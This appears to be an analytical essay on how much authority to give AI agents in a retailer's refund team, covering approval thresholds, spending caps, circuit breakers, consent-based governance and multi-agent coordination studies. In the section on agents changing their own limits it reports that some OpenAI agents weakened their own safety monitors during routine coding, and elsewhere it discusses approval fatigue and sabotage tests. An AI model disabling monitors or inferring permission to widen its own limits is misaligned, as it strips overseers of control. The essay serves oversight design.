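The refund team's payment agent must hand a case to Joan when a payment would exceed its spending limit, so someone has to set that limit. If it is too low, Joan will spend her day approving small refunds, and if it is too high, expensive mistakes will reach customers' accounts before anyone sees them. Organisations that delegate to people face the same choice and have tried several rules for how much a person may decide alone.

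### Four rules

Under the strictest rule, someone else approves each act in advance, as the monitors did for Punjab's purchasing officers.

The advice process, which Dennis Bakke introduced at the power company AES, is looser. In the version in Corporate Rebels' *advice process*, a person who notices a problem makes a proposal, seeks advice from people who are affected or know the subject, and then decides. Reinventing Organizations Wiki's *Decision Making* stresses that the decider must consider all relevant advice, but that nobody can block the decision.

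Holacracy's default goes further, because role-holders don't have to consult anyone. Its constitution lets them "take any action or make any decision" to enact their role's purpose or accountabilities, unless a rule forbids it. They need permission to affect another role's domain, or to affect something their own circle controls if the effect would be very difficult or expensive to undo. In *Holacracy*, Farkhondeh and Müller analysed Robertson's book on the system and concluded that the system is still bureaucratic, because it standardises so much in writing. Role-holders can act without asking only because the rules already record the limits of their authority.

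The loosest rule is to act first and report afterwards. Holacracy allows this as an exception called "Individual Initiative", which lets people go beyond their roles or break rules. They must act in good faith, expect to solve more problems than they cause, and spend nothing they weren't already authorised to spend. To break a policy or enter someone else's domain, they must also believe that waiting would lose much of the value. Afterwards they must explain what they did to the people affected, help repair any damage, and stop doing it if asked. Spindle takes a similar approach within roles. Ruz reports that its staff ask whether an idea is "safe enough to try" and hold back only if it could do serious, irreversible harm.

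| Rule | Judgement it assumes | Restraint it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each act | The reviewer can recognise a bad request | The actor waits for an answer |
| Advice, then decide | The actor knows whose advice matters and when to reject it | The actor asks before making up its mind |
| Act freely outside others' domains | The actor knows its limits and what would be hard to undo | The actor stops at a boundary even when its goal lies beyond it |
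| Act, then report | The actor can weigh the benefit against harm to others | The actor reports its own mistakes and doesn't repeat them |

Agents have a mixed record on restraint, so a team that lets them act freely still needs software that enforces the boundaries.

One of holacracy's procedures could go badly wrong with agents. A role-holder can announce in writing a plan that affects another role's domain, and has permission to go ahead if nobody objects within a reasonable time. This works when colleagues receive a few announcements a week. An agent could send 200 a day, and if nobody objected, it would probably be because nobody had read them.

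### When approval becomes the bottleneck

Joan would need 80 minutes a day to approve 40 refunds, even at the two minutes per issue that Washington State's pilot reached in its meetings. If the retailer grew and the agents handled 400 refunds a day, she would need more than 13 hours.

Software companies already face this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at one company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling their output with AI, measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. By April 2026 the average active developer was writing about 2.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

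The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. Review changed as a result:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed automatically by AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer wrote about as many reviews with comments each month as before, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. Even so, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion than other work of similar size by the same developer. The company kept up mainly by having work bypass its human reviewers.

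It is less clear what the company lost. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught the same errors, or perhaps people had not been catching many. But reversals are a crude measure of quality because they miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review.

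Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. After developers adopted all three generations of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, they saved 180% more changes to their code and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that people still perform, such as reviewing code and launching products.

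They put a number on this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Their estimate for AI output and human effort is 0.25, and any value below one means that extra AI output cannot fully make up for a shortage of human effort. If the two inputs have equal weight at some stage of production, the stage's output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the AI's output and H is human effort, both set to 1 at the start. If A grows without limit and H stays the same, Y rises only to 1.26. The equal weights are just for illustration, but there is a ceiling whatever the weights.

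The study cannot separate review from the other human steps, and some of the extra code may never have been meant for release. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides more direct evidence on review, from open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, but less than 30% of pull requests from developers who run fleets of agents. In early 2024, before those developers used agents, people reviewed only about 50% of their pull requests, so the agents account for only part of the gap.

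### How carefully people approve

People may approve a request without reading it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of these requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work, which suggests that they think harder about a plan than about one command among dozens.

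Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline in longer sessions.

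The company was using these results to justify making its own checker the default, so independent confirmation would be welcome. The testers may have been less careful than people at work because none of their own code was at risk, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to these factors, and it is the more useful result for anyone designing a review.

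Experienced users tend to stop approving each step. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they now oversee the agent by stepping in when something goes wrong. This can work for a coding task that lasts half an hour, but a refund takes seconds and would be finished before Joan could interrupt it.

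### When a review pays

A review is worth doing when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that an act is wrong, d is the share of errors that the reviewer catches, L is the loss from an error that gets through, and c is the cost of the review.

Suppose that 2% of the payment agent's refunds are wrong and that Joan would catch 70% of the errors. Each review takes three minutes of her time, worth £1. She would prevent an error in 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014 of cases, or 14 in every thousand. Review is therefore worthwhile when an error would cost more than £1 ÷ 0.014, or about £71.

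The loss can differ from the amount of the refund. If the agent sends £43 when it should have sent £38, the retailer loses £5. If it wrongly holds back a refund, the retailer may lose a customer worth far more than the kettle. If a wrong refund usually means losing the whole payment, Joan could let the agent pay up to about £70 alone. The £50 limit she has been using leaves some margin, since reviewing a £50 refund would cost more than it saves until the error rate reached about 2.9%.

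Automated checks are worth using much more widely. A check that costs 2p and catches 89% of errors pays for itself once the loss from an error exceeds £1.12. With that check in place, only 0.22% of refunds would still be wrong. If Joan caught 70% of those, her review would pay for itself only where the loss from an error exceeded about £650.

That last figure is probably too low, because errors that get past one check are often hard for the next one to catch. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated checker missed. If Joan did no better with the refunds that the checker missed, her review would be worth its cost only for refunds above about £8,800. A second reviewer adds most by checking something the first did not, such as whether a customer's story makes sense.

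### Where the formula fails

The formula treats d as fixed, but Joan's attention depends on how much she has to read. If she caught only 13.6% of errors, the threshold would rise from £71 to £368. At 5%, it would be £1,000. A higher threshold means that Joan's review of the payments below it is no longer worth the £1 it costs. It doesn't make those payments safe, so they need some other protection. Joan can find out how attentive she is by having Karim slip a few known errors into her queue, much as Anthropic did. If she misses most of them, the team should send her fewer cases.

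An irreversible act that could close the business needs approval or a technical block, whatever the formula gives. Suppose a mistake could expose the whole customer database and cost the retailer £500,000, enough to close it. If the chance is one in 100,000 per act and Joan would catch 70% of such mistakes, each review is worth £3.50, well above its cost. If the chance is one in a million, a review is worth only 35p, which is less than it costs. The team could never tell from a year of records which probability was right, and a business that has closed cannot make up the loss from later savings.

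Such a rule need not create much work. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A refund is hard to recover once the customer has the money, so the retailer could hold each one for a few hours to give people time to notice a mistake and cancel it.

The formula also assumes that errors occur separately. With 40 refunds a day averaging £30, a 2% error rate means slightly less than one mistake and a loss of £24 a day on average. But copies of one model with the same instructions may all make the same mistake. The agents might pay every refund correctly for 49 days, then misread a new form and get all 40 wrong on the fiftieth. The average loss is still £24 a day, so the formula gives the same answer, but the retailer loses £1,200 at once. If the agent that checks payments is another copy of the same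 model, it may well misread the form too.

Finally, p can rise as a task goes on. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes a test in which agents worked repeatedly on the same files. After 20 rounds, strong models had lost about 19–34% of the files' accuracy. That averages 1–2% per round, which a reviewer of any single round could easily overlook. For Python programming, the average loss was less than 1% over the 20 rounds. Microsoft designed the test to stress models, so ordinary work may go better, but long tasks should still have a check partway through.

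### A cap on the whole day

The team also needs a cap on the total amount the payment agent can send, because a limit on each payment doesn't limit the number of payments. If a fault made the agent send £49 repeatedly, it could make 1,000 payments and lose £49,000 without exceeding its £50 limit.

The cap should depend on how much the team can afford to lose and how long a fault could run before someone stopped it:

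D = B ÷ (s × T)

Here D is the daily cap, B is the largest loss the team will accept from one fault, s is the share of each payment that would be lost, and T is the number of days the fault could continue.

Suppose the retailer can absorb a loss of £3,000. A wrong refund loses the whole payment, so s is 1. Joan checks a few refunds each afternoon. A fault that began just after her check could run for a day before the next one, and she might miss it the first time, so she sets T at two days. The cap is then £3,000 ÷ 2 = £1,500 a day. Refunds total £1,200 on an ordinary day, so the cap would seldom stop legitimate payments. If business grew, Joan could check twice a day, which would halve T and raise the cap to £3,000.

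A small sample is enough to detect a fault that affects every case. If every refund is wrong and Joan catches 70% of the errors she looks at, she has less than a 3% chance (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) of missing the fault after checking three refunds. If she caught only 13.6%, she would miss it about 64% of the time. Three random checks would rarely include an occasional wrong refund, but occasional errors cost the retailer little.

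The cap must cover all copies of the agent together. Three copies with caps of £1,500 a day each could lose £9,000 in two days if they shared a fault. The £50 limit should apply to the total for each order, so that the agent cannot make two payments of £40 where one payment of £80 would have needed Joan's approval.

### A fuller proposal

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, 2026) is the most complete proposal for granting authority to agents. It proposes that whoever delegates a task should match the agent's freedom to the task, and lists 11 features to consider, including how much harm a failure would do, how easily someone can check the result and whether anyone can undo it.

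An agent would have standing permission for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, it would get permission only when needed and only for that task, with a person's approval where appropriate. An agent that delegated part of a task could pass on only the permissions needed for that part. New or unreliable agents would face caps on the value of their transactions and gain freedom as their record improved. If an agent's reputation fell suddenly or a monitor detected suspicious behaviour, an automatic "circuit breaker" would cancel its permissions and those of any agents working for it.

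Because human reviewers have limits, Tomašev and colleagues also want routine cases to go through without interruption and uncertain ones to require the reviewer to give reasons or step in. They warn against adding a person to the process merely to take the blame, which would be Joan's position if she had to approve 400 refunds a day and answer for every one. They add that small, predictable tasks should skip most of these procedures, because the overhead would outweigh the tasks' value.

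The most direct criticism, in *Ingest*, a page of notes on the paper, is that nobody had built or tested any of the protocols. *AESP*, a later design for agents that make payments, turns some of the requirements into eight fixed checks and a queue for human review. This makes the proposal more concrete, but showing that the checks prevent losses is much harder than building them.

Reputation is a weak point in the proposal. As Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, an agent can earn a good record by taking only easy tasks. Its record may also be a poor guide to its behaviour after a developer updates the model. And a hundred agents with excellent records may share a flaw that has not yet appeared in any of them. Tomašev and colleagues warn about dependence on a few models, but a reputation score would not reveal this danger.

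Much of the rest, including contracts enforced by software and cryptographic proofs of completed work, is for agents that belong to strangers and trade with one another. A retailer that controls all its agents can do without most of it, but should still have a circuit breaker, such as one that stops all payments if an hour's total reaches three times the usual amount.

### Which rule to give an agent

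The refund team doesn't need to choose one rule for everything its agents do:

| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read an order or draft a reply | Act, then record it |
| Pay an approved refund of up to £50 within the daily cap | Act freely within the role |
| Judge a claim that Karim's rules don't clearly cover | Ask Karim for advice, then decide |
| Exceed either limit, or change the customer database | Get approval first |

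Slow approval delays agents as well as people, and it matters more with agents because one person may have to review the work of many of them. Loss of attention affects only the people in the team, at least on Anthropic's evidence. An automated checker can instead miss the same kind of error every time.

The advice process is untested with agents. It works only if the decider is willing to reject advice, and Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to be reluctant to challenge what they are asked to do. The assessment agent might therefore treat a casual suggestion from Karim as an order. Karim could test this by giving it bad advice on old claims. Reinventing Organizations Wiki also lists a benefit that applies only to people, which is the enthusiasm they feel when they carry out their own decisions.

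Holacracy's default suits an agent for most routine work, provided that the payment software enforces the limits. Letting an agent act first and report afterwards is riskier than letting a person do so. Employees who know they will have to explain themselves and repair the damage have good reason to think before they act. An agent can produce an explanation in seconds and loses nothing by doing so, and unless someone changes its instructions or memory, it may do the same thing again the next day.

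## Changing roles and rules by consent

The refund team will have to revise its agents' roles and limits as prices rise and customers find new ways to ask for refunds. A holacratic circle makes such changes by consent, so one reasoned objection can stop a proposal. This works well when people object because they have noticed a problem others missed. It is less clear that agents would object to proposals with real problems and accept those without.

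### One proposal, step by step

Karim still wants the intake agent to match every refund request to an order, even when the customer has no order number. Suppose he takes this to a governance meeting with Ruth and Joan, and a colleague from another team facilitates. HolacracyOne's *Holacracy Constitution V5.0* divides the process into six steps:

1. Proposal: Karim describes the requests that keep coming back as incomplete. He proposes a new accountability for the intake role, "matching every refund request to an order, by email address if necessary".
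2. Clarifying questions: Joan asks how far back the search would go. Karim may answer or decline, and the facilitator stops anyone who starts giving opinions.
3. Reactions: Ruth and Joan speak in turn, and nobody may reply. Ruth would rather make customers open an account. Joan remembers the two customers who shared an address, one of whom received the other's refund.
4. Amendment: Karim may change his proposal, but mainly to solve his own problem better. He adds a search by phone number, because some customers write from a new email address.
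5. Objections: Joan objects that refunds will go to the wrong people. The facilitator tests her objection and records it, while the others stay silent.
6. Integration: All three now look for an amendment that would remove Joan's objection and still solve Karim's problem. They agree that the agent will ask for the date and price of the purchase whenever a search finds more than one customer.

The facilitator then repeats the objection step with the amended text. Nobody objects, so the proposal passes. A circle can also handle a proposal in writing, and may set a time limit after which silence counts as no objection.

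### What counts as an objection

A concern must pass four tests to count as an objection:

| Test | Joan: refunds will go to the wrong people | Ruth: customers should open an account |
|---|---|---|
| Would the proposal make the circle worse at its work? | Yes, it would pay people who are owed nothing | She gives no reason why it would |
| Would it limit one of the objector's own roles? | Yes, mistaken refunds would use up her budget | No |
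| Would the proposal create the problem? | Yes, the team currently sends these requests back unpaid | No, customers already buy without accounts |
| Is the harm certain, or could it become serious before the circle had time to adapt? | Yes, some customers do share addresses | No |

Ruth's idea may be good, but she would have to propose it herself. The only exception to the tests is that a concern always counts if the proposal would break the constitution.

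HolacracyOne's guide, *Governance Process*, claims that the tests keep out objections based on fear, ego or office politics. They probably stop people who cannot think of a reason. But the facilitator is allowed to judge only whether the objector has given a logical argument for each test, not whether the argument is accurate or the problem is important. Someone who argues well could therefore get a false objection through. This weakness matters more with language models, which can produce a plausible argument for almost anything.

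### Consent, unanimity and majority vote

In a majority vote, Karim's original proposal would have lost by two to one, and nobody would have had a duty to help him improve it. If Ruth had liked it, it would have passed by two to one despite Joan's warning.

Under unanimity, Ruth could have stopped even the amended version. *Busting the Myth that Consensus-with-Unanimity Is Good for Communities* criticises this rule because anyone can block a proposal for any reason and the others have no recourse.

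Consent gives each member a similar power to block, but only with a reason. In sociocracy, an objection must be "argued and paramount", according to *What is the Sociocratic Circle-organization Method?*. Members need only be "not against" a decision, whereas consensus requires them to be for it. Ruth can therefore dislike Karim's proposal without blocking it.

### Studies of the procedure

Researchers have described consent far more often than they have measured its effects. In *The Organized Community*, Lund (2020) compared sociocracy, holacracy and similar systems and found that little is known about their real effects. In *Construction Principles and Design Rules in the Case of Circular Design*, Romme and Endenburg draw on tests of sociocratic design in more than 30 organisations to conclude that explicit principles help people design organisations and carry lessons from one project to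 the next. That conclusion doesn't show that consent led to better decisions, and Endenburg was testing his own method.

In *Circular organizing and triple loop learning* (1999), Romme and van Witteloostuijn concluded from a case study that the sociocratic structure tends to help people learn to make informed choices about policy. A single case can suggest how this happens, but it isn't enough to estimate how often it does.

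The most useful measurements come from the Dutch armed forces. In *Beyond command and control*, Van Baarle (2021) tested a new way of running meetings in ten teams with 133 members in total. A facilitator led each team through separate rounds for gathering information, forming opinions and deciding. In the deciding round, members either consented to a proposal or explained how to adjust it. Team leaders still commanded daily operations as usual.

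Ten teams tried the method. Nine used it for four to six meetings each, and their members answered surveys before and after. In five of these teams, scores rose for empowerment, learning, performance and psychological safety (the belief that speaking up is not risky). In the other four, most scores fell. The tenth team gave up after one meeting, when a member who was used to dominating the discussion complained to the team leader.

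The method did change some decisions. One team leader wanted a radical reorganisation, and a subordinate predicted that the team would do what the leader wanted anyway. After several meetings, the team chose a much smaller change.

The surveys are weaker evidence. Van Baarle had no control group, and over several months some teams would probably have improved and others declined however they ran their meetings. Only 74 people completed both surveys. All the team leaders had volunteered, and van Baarle was one of the two facilitators. The teams started using a facilitator, fixed speaking turns and the consent step at the same time, so the results cannot isolate the effect of consent.

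Two simulations suggest when this kind of decision-making is likely to fail. In *Unanimity Rule and Organizational Decision Making*, Romme modelled groups in which everyone had to agree. The groups could recover from severe shocks as long as the pressure to make decisions stayed below a threshold. Near that threshold, a small change could make the process collapse. Large groups were more likely to reach the threshold, which supports dividing an organisation into small circles. Sáenz-Royo, Salas-Fumás and Lozano-Rojo found that consensus was the better choice when time didn't matter, and authority when it did.

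Agents could easily overload a circle with tensions. If each of the refund team's four agents raised one every working day, the team would have 20 a week, which would take more than three hours to process at ten minutes each. Giving agents the power to object would also make proposals harder to pass. If every member had an independent 10% chance of objecting, a proposal would pass at the first attempt 73% of the time with three members (0.9³), but only 48% with seven (0.9⁷).

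### Would an agent hold out for a good objection?

Consent fails if members who see a problem give way too easily. People sometimes do so out of fear. A team leader in van Baarle's research suspected that his subordinates withheld criticism because he also assessed their performance. An AI agent has no promotion to lose but may still give way too easily.

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four agents on a classic exercise from research on human groups, ranking 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. One agent received NASA's reasoning about the items, and in some runs the researchers told the others that it was the expert. The agents discussed the ranking for four rounds, and the majority's answer then became the team's.

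Even when the agents knew who the expert was, the team's errors were 82% larger on average than the expert's alone. In one discussion, an agent wanted to move a heating unit up to seventh place. The expert disagreed, explaining that the team would be on the sunlit side of the moon in suits that controlled their temperature. Another agent then suggested eighth place as a compromise.

Teams that compromised more or whose expert gave way did worse on this exercise. Larger teams also fell further behind their expert. Pappu and colleagues suspect that developers have trained models to be too agreeable, but they didn't test this explanation.

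A compromise of this kind is a poor substitute for integration. An agent raising Joan's objection might have settled for searching by email address only when the refund was below £25. This would look fair, but some customers would still receive other people's money.

The moon exercise used small models that are now old, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Pappu and colleagues also tested teams that included stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, on 100 questions from each of five standard benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

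| Benchmark | Best single model | Team not told who was the expert | Team told who was the expert | At least one member correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

The paper reports that teams that didn't know who the expert was fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of the scores in the last column. A team could match those scores only by picking a correct member on every question that any member could answer. The same teams did only slightly worse than the best single model on four benchmarks, but clearly worse on MATH-500.

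Teams told which member was the expert beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. The researchers could name the expert for each question because they already knew how well each model had done on it. A real team seldom has that information, but it knows which role holds which records and can tell its agents that.

Compromise may also protect a team against sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues told one agent to sabotage a ranking exercise, the team's results were hardly worse, perhaps because the other agents diluted its influence. But the teams in these experiments decided by majority. Under consent, a single saboteur could block every proposal, so this protection might disappear.

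### Would an agent object only when it mattered?

A person who objects has to explain the problem in front of colleagues and then help solve it. This takes effort and can be embarrassing, so most people object only when they care about the problem. An agent can argue in seconds that its objection passes all four tests.

Suppose ten of every hundred proposals would do harm. An agent that objected to eight of the ten harmful proposals and 30% of the harmless ones would raise 35 objections, 27 of them mistaken. A colleague who objected to six of the harmful proposals and 5% of the harmless ones would raise ten or eleven objections, most of them right. The agent would catch more harmful proposals, but the team would probably stop reading its objections after a few weeks.

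The team could make an agent more selective by requiring each concern to cite a case from the records, or by allowing only a few concerns a month. Karim could also measure how selective the agent was by showing it some old proposals and a few obviously harmful ones, such as dropping the check for earlier payments, and counting its correct and mistaken objections.

### Would agents know different things?

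Seven people who see no problem with a proposal are more reassuring than one, because each has probably noticed different things. Copies of one model may all miss the same problem. Agents also tend to follow one another, as in the naming games, so a second objection may just repeat the first.

But agents in different roles can hold different records. The payment agent has the payment log, and the intake agent has customers' original messages. In another exercise by Pappu and colleagues, the agents ranked candidates for student president, and each one had private information about a different candidate. The team's error was 66% above the expert baseline when the agents didn't know who held which information, and 17% above it when they did. The 17% gap was small enough to be due to chance. Knowing who held which information made little difference in two survival exercises.

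Ruth should therefore ask each agent about its own records before it sees what the others wrote. For example, asking the intake agent "How many requests last month came from an address that two customers share?" is better than asking "Do you object?"

### Practitioners who put agents in circles

At least one user of coding agents, a doctoral researcher, has tried to organise them sociocratically. The researcher's forum post, *Sociocracy for Governing AI Agents*, describes a main agent that acts as the "general circle". It passes work to "implementation circles" and consults other circles for expertise, while a "mission circle" keeps track of the overall direction. The researcher felt that this was starting to make a difference on hard problems, but had no evidence beyond that impression.

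Each of these circles is a single agent, and the author admits that "roles" might be a better word. Nobody else is in the circle to object, so the arrangement tests the division of work but not consent.

In *Reflections on organization, emergence, and control in sociotechnical systems*, De Florio (2014) argued that sociocracy applies only to human organisations, because people have to take part in its circle meetings. He wrote before AI agents could follow a discussion and reply to it. His claim follows from how he defined sociocracy, and he didn't test it on machines.

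### Should agents change their own limits?

There is a reasonable case for letting agents change roles and rules by consent. The payment agent may be the first to notice that kettles now cost £52, so every refund for one goes to Joan. Limits that only people can change may stay out of date for months, as roles did in the holacratic companies that Sua-Ngam-Iam and Kühl studied. Agents could adjust them daily, and a record of every change would let people reverse a bad one.

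The main argument against letting an agent raise its own limit is that the limit protects the team when the agent's judgement is wrong, and the agent would use the same judgement to decide whether to raise it. An agent that misread a form and concluded that it owed customers thousands of pounds would seem to have a good reason to raise its daily cap. Joan's calculation that a fault could cost no more than £3,000 holds only if the agent cannot change the cap.

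Small changes can also add up. If the payment agent raised its £50 limit by 10% a week, the limit would be almost £600 after six months. Each increase would look safe to try, and holacracy's tests favour changes that a circle can correct later, so there might never be a valid objection to the next one.

Agents may also infer permission that nobody meant to give. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that some OpenAI agents weakened safety monitoring during routine coding work, apparently treating ordinary instructions as permission. It also reports that OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were overzealous or tended to evade monitoring. The refund team should therefore accept a change to a limit only if it appears in the governance record, and should never infer one from an instruction such as "clear the queue by five o'clock".

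Holacracy restricts people in a similar way. *Rules that Can Be Modified in Holacracy v5.0* lists the rules that a circle may replace with a policy, including those for tactical meetings and authorising spending. But a circle cannot drop the objection step from its governance meetings, even if its members want to.

The case for faster changes is much stronger when an agent wants to tighten a limit. If the payment agent notices several odd claims, it could lower its own limit to £20 for the rest of the day and tell Joan. The lower limit still needs to expire, because an agent that kept its limit at zero would send every refund to Joan.

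### What to let agents do

Agents should be able to raise tensions. Holacracy requires a real example of each tension, which the payment agent can easily give by listing the order numbers of the refunds it had to delay. To keep the meetings short, the coordinator agent could group the tensions by cause, so that people discuss forty delayed kettle refunds as one item. Ruth could then present the proposal. Holacracy gives the lead link a similar duty when the only people filling a role are outsiders who don't do everything a member would.

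Agents should also comment on proposals, but a person should have to adopt an agent's concern before it can block one. Joan would check the payment log and, if the problem was real, object in her own name. The team loses little this way when the concern is sound, and it avoids most of the mistaken objections.

Agents shouldn't vote, because anyone who could start more copies of an agent could win. Their agreement shouldn't count as consent either. In a written process with a time limit, agents would always reply in time but people might not, so a proposal made on a Friday evening could pass before any person had read it. Changes to an agent's limits should need an explicit yes from Ruth and from whoever controls the domain.

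| Finding about people | Verdict for agents |
|---|---|
| A facilitator who protects speaking turns may make people less afraid to speak | Applies only to the people in the team |
| Members who know better give way to the group | Appears in agents from a different cause, so reassurance is unlikely to help |
| Having to give reasons keeps out weak objections | Untested, and doubtful because reasons cost an agent so little |
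| Large groups get stuck when everyone can block a decision | Untested, since the evidence is a simulation |

Karim could test how useful the agents' comments are. He could give the agents the team's proposals from last year as they stood before each meeting, without the outcomes, and count how often the agents warned of a problem that later occurred.

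## Coordinating several teams of people and agents

The members of a seven-person team can keep track of one another's work. Coordination is harder for a retailer with several teams, because a mistake or delay in one team can stop the work of another. Medium struggled to coordinate its teams under holacracy, and replacing some of its people with agents would not have solved the problem.

### Pairs and links

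A group of n members contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 24 members form 276 pairs. If all the members deal directly with one another, someone in any of these pairs may forget to pass something on to the other.

Suppose the same 24 form four circles of six, and each circle sends two links to a common circle, as holacracy does with its lead link and rep link. Each circle has 15 pairs, for a total of 60. The eight links form 28 pairs in the common circle, but the 60 already include four of these, because both links come from the same circle. The total is 60 + 28 − 4 = 84.

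The saving grows with size. Forty-eight members form 1,128 pairs, but eight circles of six, linked in the same way, need only 232.

The drawback is that 192 of the original 276 pairs no longer deal with each other directly. A message between ordinary members of different circles goes from the sender to their circle's link, then to the other circle's link, then to the recipient. If each of these three steps preserves a detail nine times in ten, the detail arrives 73% of the time (0.9³). Links are also busier than their colleagues, with 11 relationships each instead of five.

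The link is most likely to leave out details that seem unimportant, such as a condition on an approval or a doubt about a figure. Groups of agents have the same difficulty. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single agent has the whole history of a task in one place, while a group has to compress it into messages.

### When less hierarchy suits the work

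Links are a light form of hierarchy, and some work needs more hierarchy than other work. *How to get better at flatter designs* (Reitzig, 2022) draws on earlier research and company cases to explain when a flatter structure is likely to benefit a company. Reitzig thinks it can help one that wants to be more creative, get products to market sooner, or attract and keep staff.

How much hierarchy teams need depends largely on how much their tasks rely on one another. Wikipedia can manage with little because people working on one article seldom need to consult those working on another. When tasks are less separate, teams spend more time talking and are more likely to duplicate work. Reitzig advises limiting the size of creative teams and placing them within a larger hierarchy, because each new member adds less information than the last and requires more communication.

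Someone also has to resolve exceptions, meaning the problems and conflicts that nobody planned for. Reitzig describes three ways to do this without an ordinary manager:

- Members can vote, as fans did on important decisions at MyFootballClub.
- Selected peers can have the authority to settle a dispute, as Wikipedia's administrators do.
- An outsider can help the members reach agreement, as coaches do for nurses at the Dutch care organisation Buurtzorg.

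Flat groups are worse at acting on expensive ideas, because reaching consensus can take longer than having a manager choose. Reitzig also sees no point in adopting holacracy to become flatter, because he thinks it replaces one type of hierarchy with another. He argues from existing evidence and doesn't measure how much any of these arrangements helps.

### Central, decentralised and independent agents

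Kim and colleagues provide measurements for agents. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group:

- In a central group, a coordinator agent divides the task, checks the parts and combines them.
- In a decentralised group, agents debate as peers until they agree.
- In an independent group, agents work alone, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- A hybrid group has a coordinator and also lets its agents talk to one another.

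The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, using nine OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models that are now old. The table gives average success rates for five of the six benchmarks. Most of the figures for independent groups are calculated from the percentage changes in the paper.

| Task | One agent | Central | Decentralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% | about 55% |
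| Research on the web | 32% | 32% | 35% | about 21% |
| Common office tasks | 63% | 62% | 66% | about 56% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% | 49% | 44% |
| Making items in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% | 17% |

Across all six benchmarks and four kinds of group, the average change from using several agents was −0.3%. Large gains in finance offset large losses in Minecraft.

In finance, one agent could study company filings while others looked at regulation and operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. A single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting it. In a centrally coordinated group, the coordinator split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although only the third had useful work to do. This matches Reitzig's point about tasks that depend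 on one another.

The groups had the same total computation budget as the single agent, so each member had less for its own reasoning, and messages used up part of that. Single agents took about seven turns per task, compared with 28 for central groups and 44 for hybrid ones. The results are a good guide to dividing a fixed budget, but they don't show what a company would gain by paying for more computation.

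The best-supported finding from Kim and colleagues is that adding agents seldom helps once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Newer models exceed that level on many kinds of work, so an organisation should try one agent before designing a team.

### How errors grow

Kim and colleagues estimate an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent groups, 7.8 for decentralised ones, 5.1 for hybrid ones and 4.4 for centralised ones, compared with 1 for a single agent.

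These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. They do not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers, and the comparable ratio for failed tasks is about 1.1 to 1.3. The estimate of extra work is also hard to interpret for independent agents, because the researchers counted no coordination failures among them. It did not predict success once the researchers took other features of the groups into account.

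The paper's classification of individual mistakes is more useful. Agents working alone failed to use an earlier fact in about 16–25% of cases. The rate was 24% in independent groups, 11% in decentralised groups and 8% in centralised ones. A coordinator that compares several reports can therefore recover details that one agent overlooked, even though passing messages loses others.

But a coordinator can spread its own mistakes. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) modelled how an error moves through a group of agents. The error quickly reached most of them when they communicated through a hub, and spread more slowly when they were decentralised. The two results are compatible if the coordinator catches other agents' errors but nobody checks the coordinator. A link between two teams can spread errors in the same way, so both teams should be able to see the original records.

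### Changing roles and procedures separately

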